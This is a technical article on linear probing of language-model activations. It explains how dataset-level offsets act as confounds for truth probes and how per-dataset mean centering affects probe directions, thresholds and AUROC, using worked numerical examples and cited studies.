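# Dataset means as confounds in linear probing, and centering as a control

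## Probes, datasets and the average activation

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, to test whether they contain information about a property of the input, such as the topic of a text or whether a statement is true. Texts from one dataset usually share other features too, and these shift the activations by roughly the same amount for every text. A well-known weakness of linear probing is that a probe can score well by using this shift, without having found the property. The shift is then a confound, because it is correlated with the property in the data and can stand in for it. The usual control is centering, which subtracts the dataset's average activation from each text's activation. Centering takes one line of code and often helps, but it can also erase the property from the activations or make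 it appear where the model doesn't represent it.

### From a text to a score

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The model's layers then run in sequence, each adding its output to every list. An activation is the list for one token after one layer. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, an activation has 4,096 numbers. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) fed this model one statement at a time and kept only the last token's activation at layer 12, where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each class. Each statement became a single point in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

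The reason for probing the last token comes from an experiment in *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which looked for where a model stores information about whether a statement is true. Marks and Tegmark gave Llama-2-13B a prompt that ended with the claim that Chicago is in Canada and asked for TRUE or FALSE. Then they copied in activations from a second run, in which the city was Toronto, one token and one layer at a time, and recorded which copies moved the answer towards TRUE. As expected, copying changed the answer at the city's name and at the very end of the prompt. It also changed the answer at the statement's last word and the period after it, and Marks and Tegmark took this as a sign that the model summarizes the whole statement there.

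A linear probe turns an activation $x$ into one number, its score:

$$s(x) = w \cdot x = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d$$

The list of weights $w$ is the probe's direction, and the score measures how far the activation lies along it. The probe labels the statement true if $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold $c$ and false otherwise. Many implementations map the score to the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, and use 0.5 as the threshold. The sigmoid keeps scores in the same order, so this is equivalent to a threshold on the original score. The code printed in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) defines its linear probe as one layer with 4,096 inputs and one output, followed by a sigmoid, so the probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers.

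Probes are deliberately small. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced them to study what the individual layers of a network contribute, and a more complex probe might work out the answer by itself. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) lists this worry among the standard objections to probing. There are several ways to choose $w$. Logistic regression fits it to labeled examples, a mass-mean probe takes the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones, and contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses no labels.

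### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of statements that score on the correct side of the threshold. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so it does not depend on a threshold. An AUROC of 1 means that every true statement scores higher than every false one, 0.5 is what random scores would give, and 0 means that every false statement scores higher than every true one.

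Suppose three true statements about cities score 4, 3 and 1, and three false ones score 2, −1 and −2. With the threshold at 0, the probe gets five of six right, an accuracy of 83 percent. There are nine ways to pair a true statement with a false one, and only one pair is in the wrong order (the true statement scoring 1 and the false one scoring 2), so AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Now take six statements about Spanish words that score ten points higher: 14, 13 and 11 for the true ones, 12, 9 and 8 for the false. AUROC is still 0.89, but accuracy at the old threshold drops to 50 percent because the probe labels all six true. Moving the threshold to 10 brings accuracy back to 83 percent.

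Something similar happens with real probes. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes on medical facts written in several styles, including textbook prose and colloquial speech, and found that a threshold tuned on one style did not carry over to another even where the ranking did. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) scored texts for breaches of regulations and likewise found that the direction was reusable in new domains, but a fixed threshold raised the false alarm rate to as high as 77 to 94 percent.

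Changing a probe's threshold does not change how it ranks examples, so it cannot correct a poor ranking on a new dataset. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) transferred hazard probes between two benchmarks for models that take both images and text. Thresholds set for a 5 percent false-alarm rate on the first benchmark produced rates of up to 79.5 percent on the second. Resetting the thresholds brought the rate back to about 5 percent, but the probes still found far fewer hazards than probes trained on the second benchmark.

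### What the items of a dataset share

Marks and Tegmark built most of their datasets from templates. The template "The city of [city] is in [country]" yields statements such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" (true) and "The city of Baghdad is in China" (false). The template "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'" yields statements such as "The Spanish word 'imaginar' means 'to imagine'" (true) and "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" (false). In the versions that Bürger and colleagues used, the first dataset has 1,496 statements and the second has 354.

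Every city appears once with its own country and once with a wrong one. Marks and Tegmark drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country occurs in the true statements, so an ending like "China" doesn't indicate whether a statement is true. Half of the Spanish words appear with their correct translation and half with a random one. The true share of a group, written $p$, is the proportion of its items that are true. A group is balanced when $p$ is one half, and both of these datasets are approximately balanced. Balance makes accuracy easier to interpret. In a dataset with nine false statements for every true one, a probe that labels everything false is 90 percent accurate even though it can't tell true statements from false ones.

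Garg tested how well wording alone predicts whether a statement is true, using classifiers that saw only words and letter sequences and no language model. They got 46 percent right on the city statements and 65 percent on the Spanish ones, where chance is about 50 percent, though the Spanish test set was small and the margin of error wide. But wording can predict the labels even in a balanced dataset. On a third family of datasets, which compares numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"), the classifiers got 97 to 99 percent right, presumably because a sentence that opens with "ninety-eight is larger" is nearly always true.

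The city statements, both true and false, have the same topic, nearly the same wording, about the same length and the same final token. The Spanish statements are just as uniform among themselves but differ from the city statements in most of these features. These features all affect the activation but are unrelated to truth. The effect of the last token alone can be large. When Marks and Tegmark took the activation over the last word instead of the period, statements ending in "China" sometimes clustered together whether true or false.

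The China statements form a group inside a dataset. Here, a "group" is any set of texts that share a source, topic, template or answer word, and that may therefore share an offset in their activations. For example, *Why2Speak* (2026) studied whether an assistant's activations indicate that it is about to step into a conversation. The examples with an intervention came from reconstructed scenarios, and many of those without one came from ordinary background dialogue, so a probe could succeed by telling the two sources apart. Within a single family of scenarios, the probe's performance before the model had reasoned about the case fell close to what could be predicted from the text alone.

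### The group mean

The group mean is the average activation of a group. For a group $g$ with $n$ items $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

$$\mu_g = \frac{1}{n}\,(x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n),$$

and the average runs over each of the 4,096 positions separately. Centering replaces every $x_i$ by $x_i - \mu_g$. An invented model whose activations have two numbers is enough to see the effect. Let the first number be the truth coordinate, the position along the direction that encodes truth, with +1 for true and −1 for false. The second depends mostly on the kind of statement.

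| Statement | Activation | Group mean | After centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sevastopol is in Ukraine (true) | (+1, 5) | (0, 6) | (+1, −1) |
| Baghdad is in China (false) | (−1, 7) | (0, 6) | (−1, +1) |
| "imaginar" means "to imagine" (true) | (+1, −2) | (0, −3) | (+1, +1) |
| "silla" means "neighbor" (false) | (−1, −4) | (0, −3) | (−1, −1) |

Before centering, the second number separates cities from Spanish words. Centering removes that separation but leaves the truth coordinate unchanged, because half the statements in each group are true and so the truth coordinates average to zero. With nine true statements to one false, they would average $0.9 - 0.1 = +0.8$, and centering would subtract that from each truth coordinate. In general, the average is $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the fraction of statements that are true.

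In real models the offsets are large, and part of each offset is shared across datasets. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) averaged the activations of GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, separately over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, and listed the vocabulary words closest to each average. All three lists had the same top five words, including "unthinkable", "enormous" and "fateful". After they subtracted the average over general training text, the closest words included "enchanted" and "mystical" for fantasy, "interstellar" for science fiction, and "victorious" for sports. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) measures the shared part. In the small model Pythia-160m, the centers of different clusters of activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.362 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle), and centering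 reduced it to 0.002.

Jorgensen and colleagues subtracted one general average from all activations, which preserves what is specific to the fantasy genre. Subtracting each group's own mean removes both the general offset and what is specific to that group. This would remove the differences that a genre study is trying to find, but for a truth probe, removing the differences between groups is the goal.

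### Contrast pairs and principal components

Groups also arise by design. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022), which introduced CCS, completes each yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", once with "Yes" and once with "No". This gives a contrast pair, with one true member and one false. The two members also differ in their last word, a difference the method is not meant to measure. All the "Yes" completions form one group and all the "No" completions another. If the answer to half of the questions is yes, each group is half true and half false.

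Principal component analysis (PCA) is the common way to look at activations without labels. It finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. Marks and Tegmark centered each templated dataset, plotted the first two components, and saw true and false statements separate in the two larger Llama-2 models they studied. But PCA finds whatever varies most, and in a mixture of datasets truth accounts for only a small part of the variance. Bürger and colleagues found two components related to truth that accounted for about 10 percent of the variance in raw activations. After they centered every dataset and averaged its true and false items separately, the share was over 60 percent. Some of that increase comes from the averaging, which discards the differences between individual statements, so comparing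 the two figures does not isolate the effect of centering.

### Why truth is the test case

A truth probe has to generalize further than a probe for the sentiment of film reviews, which only needs to classify film reviews correctly. Burns and colleagues wanted a way to learn what a model knows in domains where human supervision becomes less effective, so the probe has to be trained on easy subjects and then work on others.

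Early probes often failed to generalize. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers in 2023 to recognize true statements from activations, and that Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that such probes failed on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark suspected that the probes had found features that merely correlate with truth in the training data, and they focused their own tests on transfer between datasets. The results were mixed. Mass-mean probes trained only on comparisons of numbers labeled 97 percent of the Spanish statements correctly in both larger models, while Garg's wording-only classifier, trained on the same comparisons, got 49 percent. Probes trained on the city statements and tested on the same statements with "not" inserted got 75 percent in the 13-billion-parameter model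 and 37 percent, worse than chance, in the 70-billion-parameter model.

Each new subject shifts the activations by a different offset, which is a good reason to center. But the share of true statements in a new subject is unknown, and that share determines how much of the truth signal the group mean contains. When does subtracting a group's mean remove a confound, and when does it remove or create the property under study?

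## How a dataset's mean misleads a probe, and what subtracting it removes

Predicting how centering affects a probe requires an assumption about how a dataset's offset and the truth signal combine in an activation. The simplest assumption is that they add. Each activation is then its dataset's offset, plus or minus a fixed truth signal depending on whether the text is true, plus whatever is specific to that text. Real activations fit this only roughly, but it is enough to calculate what a probe learns from a mixture of datasets and how subtracting each dataset's mean changes the result.

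### An additive model

For item $j$ in group $i$, let

$$x_{ij} = m_i + y_{ij}\,t + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

The vector $m_i$ is the group's offset, $y_{ij}$ is +1 for a true item and −1 for a false one, $t$ is the truth direction, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise that averages to zero. There is only one $t$, so the model assumes that truth shifts the activation in the same way in every group. The group mean is not quite the same thing as the offset. If $p_i$ is the group's true share, then

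$$\mu_i = m_i + (2p_i - 1)\,t,$$

and the two coincide only when the group is balanced.

Now pool several groups and subtract the average false activation from the average true one, which is how a mass-mean probe gets its direction. Let $a_i$ be the share of all true items that come from group $i$, and $b_i$ the share of all false items that come from it. The true items average $\sum_i a_i m_i + t$ and the false items average $\sum_i b_i m_i - t$, so the difference is

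$$d = 2t + \sum_i (a_i - b_i)\,m_i.$$

The sum on the right is the contamination. Each group contributes to it in proportion to how unevenly it supplies the two classes. If every group has the same proportion of true examples, $a_i$ equals $b_i$ throughout and the offsets cancel, however large they are. Because the $a_i$ add up to 1 and so do the $b_i$, adding one fixed vector to every $m_i$ leaves $d$ unchanged. Subtracting a single mean computed over all the data therefore does not change the direction of a mass-mean probe; only subtracting separate means for separate groups can.

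In a simplified example, a model's activations have only a truth coordinate and a topic coordinate, with no noise for now. Two datasets contain 100 statements each. Every statement in dataset A has a topic coordinate of +5, and 80 are true, while every statement in dataset B has a topic coordinate of −5, and 20 are true.

| Statements | Number | (Truth, topic) | Score before centering | (Truth, topic) after centering |
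|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, true | 80 | (+1, +5) | 32 | (+0.4, 0) |
| A, false | 20 | (−1, +5) | 28 | (−1.6, 0) |
| B, true | 20 | (+1, −5) | −28 | (+1.6, 0) |
| B, false | 80 | (−1, −5) | −32 | (−0.4, 0) |

A contains 80 percent of the true statements and 20 percent of the false ones, so $a - b$ is 0.6 for A and −0.6 for B. The difference of class means is 2 on truth and $0.6 \times 5 + (-0.6) \times (-5) = 6$ on topic. Its cosine with the truth direction is $2/\sqrt{2^2 + 6^2} = 0.32$, so the probe points about 72 degrees away from truth. The scores in the table come from this direction. With the threshold at 0, halfway between the class averages, the probe labels everything in A true and everything in B false. It classifies 160 of the 200 statements correctly (80 percent), whereas the truth coordinate alone would classify all 200 correctly.

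Centering subtracts (+0.6, +5) from A and (−0.6, −5) from B, which makes the topic coordinate 0 for every statement. The true statements now average +0.64 on truth and the false ones −0.64, so the difference of class means is 1.28 on truth and 0 on topic, which is exactly the truth direction. The difference on truth is smaller than the original 2 because A and B have different shares of true statements, so subtracting their means also removes some of the truth signal.

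### A contaminated direction

The contaminated probe still ranks the statements correctly inside each dataset, 32 above 28 and −28 above −32, but only because the example has no noise. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1 added to both coordinates, its AUROC inside either dataset is 0.67, compared with 0.92 for the truth coordinate alone. The probe does worse because it multiplies the topic coordinate, whose noise is unrelated to truth, by six and the truth coordinate by only two.

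A probe fitted by least squares is affected much less, because it accounts for how widely each class spreads along each coordinate. Topic varies a lot within both the true and the false statements, so the probe gives it a weight of only 0.35 for every 2 on truth, and the probe's direction has a cosine of 0.98 with the truth direction. Even this small weight raises accuracy on fresh statements from the same mixture to about 88 percent, compared with 84 percent for the truth coordinate alone, because topic predicts truth in this mixture. But it also raises the share of false statements in A that are labeled true from 16 percent to 45 percent. A test on a random split of the pooled data would show only the improvement in accuracy.

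Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced this kind of contamination in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. Steering adds a vector to a model's activations while it generates text, so that the text expresses a chosen concept. Like a mass-mean probe, their steering vector is one mean minus another, in this case the average activation for the target concept minus the grand mean over all concept classes. By the reasoning above, subtracting the grand mean removes whatever all classes share, including any common topic mix, but leaves any difference between the target's topics and those of the other classes.

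The experiment used ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, and grouped the instructions into five topic clusters by their activations. It compared two datasets of equal size, one with the natural proportions of topics and one with about 90 percent of its examples from a single cluster. A language model rated the steered texts from 0 to 2 on whether the concept was present, whether the text still addressed the instruction and whether it was fluent, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. With the grand mean as the only control, the score was 0.565 on the natural dataset and 0.306 on the skewed one. The vectors from the skewed dataset had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so about 72 percent of their squared length lay along that direction.

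Xenos and colleagues attribute the lower score to this contamination, and their oracle condition is good evidence for that. They used the known topic labels to remove only the topic direction from the skewed vectors, and the score returned to 0.583. Their own remedy, a contrastive covariance projection, needs no topic labels. (They abbreviate it as CCS, but it is unrelated to contrast-consistent search.) It finds the directions along which the target class varies more than the other classes do on average, and projects the steering vector onto them. Topic also varies within the other classes, so the projection removes most of it. The projected vectors had a cosine of 0.071 with the topic direction and scored 0.543.

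This experiment was small and its skew was extreme, and the quality of generated text is a less direct measure than a probe's accuracy. In the paper's larger comparison on three models, vectors measured from the grand mean still scored higher than vectors measured from one neutral class, as expected if averaging over many classes dilutes the topic mix of each. The projection raised scores by another 0.17 to 0.19 points, which suggests that subtracting the grand mean had not removed all of the unwanted signal, even without a planted skew.

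### A misplaced threshold

A probe's direction can be almost identical to the truth direction and its threshold can still be wrong for a new dataset. Suppose a probe has weights of 2 on truth and 0.4 on topic, which gives it a cosine of 0.98 with the truth direction, and that it was trained on a balanced dataset at topic +5. True statements there score 4 and false ones score 0, so the threshold is set at 2. In a balanced dataset at topic −5, true statements score 0 and false ones score −4. As with the Spanish words in the previous section, true statements still score higher than false ones, but the probe labels every statement false because all the scores are below the old threshold. The topic weight has little effect within either dataset, where topic hardly varies, but the datasets are 10 apart on topic, so scores are 4 lower in the second.

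A finite training sample can cause a small tilt like this without any systematic confound. If the offsets of two datasets differ along the truth direction itself, even a perfectly aligned probe's scores shift by that difference.

Sadhu and colleagues measured how much worse a threshold works when it is transferred to another domain, using activations from the small model Llama-3.2-1B. Their compliance texts cover 20 domains, including data protection law, financial regulation and the policies of online platforms. For each domain, they built a probe from a threshold and a direction, which was the mean activation of the compliant texts minus that of the violating texts. They then applied each domain's probe to the other 19 domains, for a total of 380 ordered pairs.

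| | Same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.952 | 0.943 on average, at least 0.79 in every pair |
| Accuracy at the midpoint threshold | 0.903 | 0.880 on average, 0.556 in the worst tail |
| False-alarm rate of a threshold set for 5 percent | 5 percent | 7 percent at the median, 26 to 31 percent at the 95th percentile |

The ranking barely changes, and in most pairs the threshold also transfers tolerably well. Accuracy falls by only 2.3 percentage points on average, but in the worst pairs it is close to chance. Without labels for a new domain, there is no way to tell in advance whether it will be one of these cases.

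Different offsets across domains would produce this pattern, but Sadhu and colleagues leave its cause open and conclude that each domain needs its own threshold. They also report that compliant and violating cases have unequal spreads. A midpoint threshold assumes equal spreads, so unequal ones can misplace it even without an offset. Centering could distinguish the two explanations. Half the cases in each domain are violations, so in the additive model each domain's mean contains the offset and no net compliance signal. If subtracting that mean brought the worst pairs back to about 90 percent, the offset was the cause.

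### When the largest variance belongs to the datasets

Offsets can mislead unsupervised methods in another way, because these methods have no labels to identify which differences matter. In the example with A and B, the variance is 25 along topic and 1 along truth. The first principal component has a cosine of 0.12 with the truth direction, which is worse than the mass-mean probe's 0.32.

Balancing true and false statements within each dataset protects a mass-mean probe, but not a probe that uses the first principal component. If half the statements in A and half in B are true, the difference of class means is 2 on truth and 0 on topic, even without centering. The first principal component is then exactly the topic direction, because topic still varies most. The offset therefore has to be correlated with the labels to systematically harm a supervised probe's direction, but it only has to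 be large to harm an unsupervised probe's.

An identity in the paper by Xenos and colleagues shows what each kind of mean subtraction removes. Measure how a group $c$ scatters around a common center. The result splits into two parts,

$$S_c = \Sigma_c + \delta_c\delta_c^{\top},$$

where $\Sigma_c$ is the covariance inside the group and $\delta_c$ is the distance from the common center to the group's own mean. PCA always subtracts one mean from all the data, and that leaves the second term untouched. In the balanced version of the example, the second term accounts for the whole variance of 25 along topic. Subtracting each dataset's own mean sets $\delta_c$ to zero and leaves only $\Sigma_c$.

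Centering leaves the variation within each dataset, and truth may not be the largest part of it. In the two-number example without noise, only truth still varies after centering, so the first component lies along the truth direction. In a real dataset, sentence length or the fame of the cities might vary more than truth does, and centering on the dataset mean does not remove that variation.

### Rankings within a dataset and across datasets

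For a fixed probe, centering changes the score of an item in group $i$ from $w \cdot x$ to $w \cdot x - w \cdot \mu_i$. Every score in the group shifts by the same amount, so neither the order of the items nor the AUROC within the group changes. The AUROC over several pooled groups can change, because it also compares true items from one group with false items from another.

The invented scores for city statements and Spanish words in the previous section show this. Each set of six had an AUROC of 0.89, but the Spanish scores were ten points higher. Pooling the sets gives 36 pairs of a true and a false statement. Every true city statement scores below every false Spanish one, and only 25 of the 36 pairs are in the right order, an AUROC of 0.69. After centering, the two sets of scores coincide and 32 pairs are in the right order, which raises the pooled AUROC to 0.89.

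Offsets can also inflate a probe's AUROC. A probe that used only the topic coordinate would have an AUROC of 0.5 within A and within B, but 0.80 on the pooled data, because most true statements are in A and most false ones are in B. Centering lowers the pooled AUROC to 0.5. A rise or fall in pooled AUROC after centering is therefore hard to interpret without the AUROC for each dataset.

The invariance also shows that centering the test data cannot repair some failures. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* trained probes to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, then applied them unchanged to two other collections. AUROC dropped by 0.12 on the medical questions of MMLU, a general knowledge test, and by 0.21 on MedMCQA, which comes from Indian entrance exams.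 A change of medical specialty within MedQA lowered AUROC by only about 0.03. Each AUROC compares correct and incorrect answers from the same collection, so an offset common to all of MedMCQA cannot have caused the drop there. The experimenters also rewrote 100 MedMCQA questions in the style of MedQA, without changing the answers, and concluded that question format did not explain the drop either. They suspect that the probe's signal is partly tied to the structure of the dataset it came from.

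In a more drastic case, Sadhu and colleagues fitted one direction to seven datasets about harmful content and tested it on benchmarks of professional conduct. AUROC was 0.294 for finance and 0.314 for law, so the probe ranked most pairs backwards. Every training dataset was half safe and half unsafe, so their offsets cancelled in the difference of class means and did not affect the direction. More likely, harmful content and professional misconduct do not share one direction $t$, so the additive model is wrong for this mixture and no choice of means can fix it.

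Centering the training data, by contrast, can change $w$ itself, and therefore the ranking on every later dataset, but only if at least two groups are centered separately. If the training data are a single dataset, subtracting its mean shifts the true and false averages by the same amount, so their difference stays the same. Logistic regression with a freely fitted intercept also finds the same direction before and after centering. If transfer improves after centering a single training dataset, the likely cause is how the test data were treated.

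### Which group, and whose mean

"Centered" can refer to several operations. The coarsest subtracts one mean from all the data. As shown above, this has no effect on a difference of class means, but it matters a great deal when the vector of interest is itself an average, as in the genre experiment by Jorgensen and colleagues. Subtracting one mean per dataset is finer, but a dataset may contain groups of its own. For example, a dataset could have 50 statements of the form "X is larger than Y", of which 40 are true, and 50 of the form "X is smaller than Y", of which 10 are true. The dataset is balanced, and its mean lies halfway between the two templates. After subtraction, the templates still sit on opposite sides of zero, and 80 percent of the statements are true in one and 20 percent in the other, as with A and B, so this dataset needs one mean per template.

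With contrast pairs, the answer word usually defines the relevant group. In other texts, too, the words closest to the probed token can have a strong effect. In the compliance experiments, Sadhu and colleagues appended one sentence in a compliant tone to texts that the probe had correctly flagged as violations, and the probe no longer flagged 72.4 percent of them. A sentence stating the opposite verdict at the start of the text changed almost nothing. So if only some texts in a dataset end with a stock phrase, the phrase may define a more important group than the topic does.

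Centering within smaller groups removes more confounds, but the group means are less reliable. With noise of standard deviation 1, the mean of 1,000 items is off by about 0.03 in each coordinate, and the mean of ten items by about 0.3. A small group is also more likely to be mostly true or mostly false, in which case its mean contains much of the truth signal. When each contrast pair is its own group, centering removes everything the two members have in common and leaves each with half the difference between them. When a group has only one item, that item equals the group mean, so centering reduces it to zero.

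Centering the test data also requires choosing which mean to subtract. For new items from a training dataset, the training mean is the natural choice, because it estimates the right offset and uses no test items. An unfamiliar dataset has no such mean. For the probe with weights 2 and 0.4, centered training statements score +2 if true and −2 if false, with the threshold at 0. Subtracting the training mean from the new dataset at topic −5 gives true statements a score of −2 and false ones −6, so the probe still labels everything false. Subtracting the new dataset's own mean gives them scores of +2 and −2, and the probe labels them correctly again.

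However, subtracting the test data's own mean requires a batch of unlabeled items, so the probe cannot score a single statement on its own. Each item's score also depends on the others in the batch, so the same statement can be classified as true in one batch and false in another. Subtracting this mean can also produce apparent structure that the model doesn't have.

### Centering as one intercept per dataset

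For least squares, centering by dataset is equivalent to a familiar regression with a separate intercept for each dataset. Suppose one predicts the label $y_{ij}$ from the activation, with common weights $w$ and an intercept $c_i$ for dataset $i$, by minimizing

$$\sum_{i,j} \left(y_{ij} - c_i - w \cdot x_{ij}\right)^2.$$

For any given $w$, the best intercept is the one that makes the errors in dataset $i$ average to zero, which is $c_i = \bar{y}_i - w \cdot \mu_i$, where $\bar{y}_i$ is the average label in the dataset. Putting this back into the sum gives

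$$\sum_{i,j} \left((y_{ij} - \bar{y}_i) - w \cdot (x_{ij} - \mu_i)\right)^2.$$

This is a regression of centered labels on centered activations, so both procedures have the same best $w$. Centering the labels is optional, because the centered activations of each dataset sum to zero, so adding a constant to that dataset's labels doesn't change $w$. The general result is the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, which economists rely on when they give each firm or country in a dataset its own intercept.

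The equivalence still holds with a penalty on large weights, which most probes of 4,096-number activations need, as long as the penalty does not apply to the intercepts. It is not exact for logistic regression, whose best intercepts do not have this simple form, and it does not apply to mass-mean probes, which fit no intercepts. In the example with A and B, including the noise, the regression with a single intercept gave topic a weight of 0.35 for every 2 on truth. Fitting two intercepts reduces the topic weight to zero, as centering does.

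Written this way, the regression also shows what happens to the differences in true share. Its prediction for an item of dataset $i$ is

$$\hat{y} = \bar{y}_i + w \cdot (x - \mu_i).$$

The second term needs only activations, so one can compute it for any new batch of statements. The first term, $\bar{y}_i = 2p_i - 1$, depends on $p_i$, the share of statements that are true, which is unknown without labels. Using a centered probe with a threshold of 0 sets this term to zero, which amounts to assuming that half of the statements in every new dataset are true.

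## Mass-mean probes and centered truth datasets

Marks and Tegmark used this zero threshold for their truth probes. They write in a footnote that "we always center our data and use unbiased probes", meaning probes without a bias term, the constant that would move the threshold away from 0. They cared more about the direction that encodes truth than about the threshold. But in their datasets, centering barely changes the mass-mean direction and changes the threshold a lot.

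### Two versions of the probe

With $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ for the average true and false activations, the direction of a mass-mean probe is

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-.$$

The simpler version of the probe scores an activation $x$ as $\sigma(\theta \cdot x)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. The other version first corrects for how the activations spread:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x).$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance, computed by subtracting $\mu^+$ from the representation of every true statement and $\mu^-$ from that of every false one, then taking the covariance of the results. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ shrinks the weight on directions in which statements of the same class differ a lot. The result is linear discriminant analysis, which goes back to a 1936 paper by R. A. Fisher.

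The corrected probe is closely related to logistic regression. If true and false activations follow normal distributions with the same covariance $\Sigma$, the log-odds that a statement is true are

$$\log\frac{P(\text{true} \mid x)}{P(\text{false} \mid x)} = \theta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x + \text{constant}.$$

Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the same direction with unlimited data, because it fits log-odds of this linear form. They use the corrected version only for held-out statements from the training dataset, and the plain difference of means for every other dataset.

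### The case against logistic regression

They prefer the plain difference because the best classifier for a dataset may not point along the direction in which the model encodes truth. Suppose truth moves an activation by (+1, 0) or (−1, 0), and a second feature, unrelated to truth, moves it by (+3, +3) or (−3, −3). The two directions are not at right angles, so the second feature also changes the first coordinate.

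| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, second feature high | (4, 3) | 4 | 1 |
| True, second feature low | (−2, −3) | −2 | 1 |
| False, second feature high | (2, 3) | 2 | −1 |
| False, second feature low | (−4, −3) | −4 | −1 |

The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the mass-mean direction is the truth direction, but it classifies just two of the four statements correctly. Logistic regression converges to (1, −1), which cancels the second feature and classifies all four correctly, but is 45 degrees away from the truth direction.

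The direction (1, 0) is better for changing what the model treats as true, while (1, −1) is better for classifying more statements from the same source. On a new dataset, either could classify better, because the cancellation helps only if the same second feature varies there too. In an early version of the paper, which studied Llama-13B, mass-mean probes transferred slightly better on average than logistic regression. In the current version, they transfer worse on Llama-2-7B and about equally well on the two larger Llama-2 models.

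The argument also assumes that the second feature is independent of truth. In the two-dataset example of the previous section, topic is at right angles to truth but correlated with it, and there the mass-mean direction was 72 degrees off. With noise of standard deviation 1, the topic coordinate of the true statements has a variance of 17, of which 16 comes from mixing the two datasets. The false statements have the same variance, and the truth coordinate varies only through the noise. The correction therefore gives

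$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 17 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 6/17 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The cosine with the truth direction rises from 0.32 to 0.985, without any centering. This is the same direction that least squares found.

Covariance correction suppresses a dataset offset without fully removing it, and works worst for offsets of moderate size. If the datasets lie at $+h$ and $-h$ on topic instead of at ±5, the corrected topic weight is $1.2h/(1 + 0.64h^2)$, compared with 2 on truth. The topic weight peaks at 0.75 when $h$ is 1.25, where the probe's cosine with the truth direction is 0.94. Larger offsets add more within-class variance along topic, so the correction shrinks the topic weight more. Centering each dataset first makes the topic weight zero for any $h$.

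In a real model, the correction also needs more data than these datasets contain. Each Llama-13B activation has 5,120 dimensions, but there are only 1,496 city statements, so the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. Researchers have to use a substitute, such as a pseudo-inverse, or add a constant to the diagonal, and the choice affects how strongly the correction suppresses a confound.

### What centering changes in these datasets

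Centering can change a mass-mean direction only when the training data pool several datasets with different shares of true statements, as shown in the previous section. Marks and Tegmark pooled some datasets, such as the city statements and their negations ("The city of Paris is not in Japan"), but both are balanced between true and false statements.

They also balanced true and false statements in the other datasets. The statements of the form "x is larger than y" cover every ordered pair of 45 numbers, and exactly one order of each pair is true. For compound statements ("It is the case both that ... and that ..."), they made each half true with probability $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 71 percent, so that both halves are true half of the time. They removed the surplus of true claims from a collection of miscellaneous claims.

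Centering matters more for their logistic regression, which also has no bias term and so can only separate the classes with a plane through the origin. If all activations lie far to one side of the origin, such a plane may separate the classes badly, even when a shifted plane would do well.

In the notes to their interactive charts, Marks and Tegmark explain that they center each dataset independently because otherwise there would be a "translational displacement" between the datasets. Centering doesn't remove variation within a dataset. Their collection of claims about companies uses three templates, and its first two principal components mostly encode which template a statement follows. They restricted the number comparisons to numbers between 51 and 99 because, with a wider range, the top components mostly reflected the sizes of the numbers.

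The probe's threshold depends on which mean one subtracts from a test set. In the early version of the paper, Marks and Tegmark describe centering the activations in each dataset on their own mean. They give no separate rule for test sets, so presumably each test set is centered on its own mean too. A threshold of 0 then suits the probe, because about half of the statements in each test set are true. Their prompting baseline, which asks the model directly whether a statement is true, uses this balance explicitly, since they chose its threshold so that half of the statements would be labeled true.

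Their transfer accuracies are therefore good evidence about directions but weak evidence about how well a probe would classify a single statement from a new topic. The results are still strong. Transfer from number comparisons to Spanish translations worked in both larger models with every probing method they tried.

### Truth or plausibility

True statements are often also likely text, so the probes might have learned to detect plausibility. To test this, Marks and Tegmark had Llama-13B generate 10,000 fragments of nonfactual text and ended each with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. Probes trained to distinguish these endings did well on the Spanish statements, where truth and text probability correlate at 0.95. They did worse than chance on other datasets, particularly those where true statements tend to be less likely than false ones. The models must therefore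 encode something related to truth beyond plausibility.

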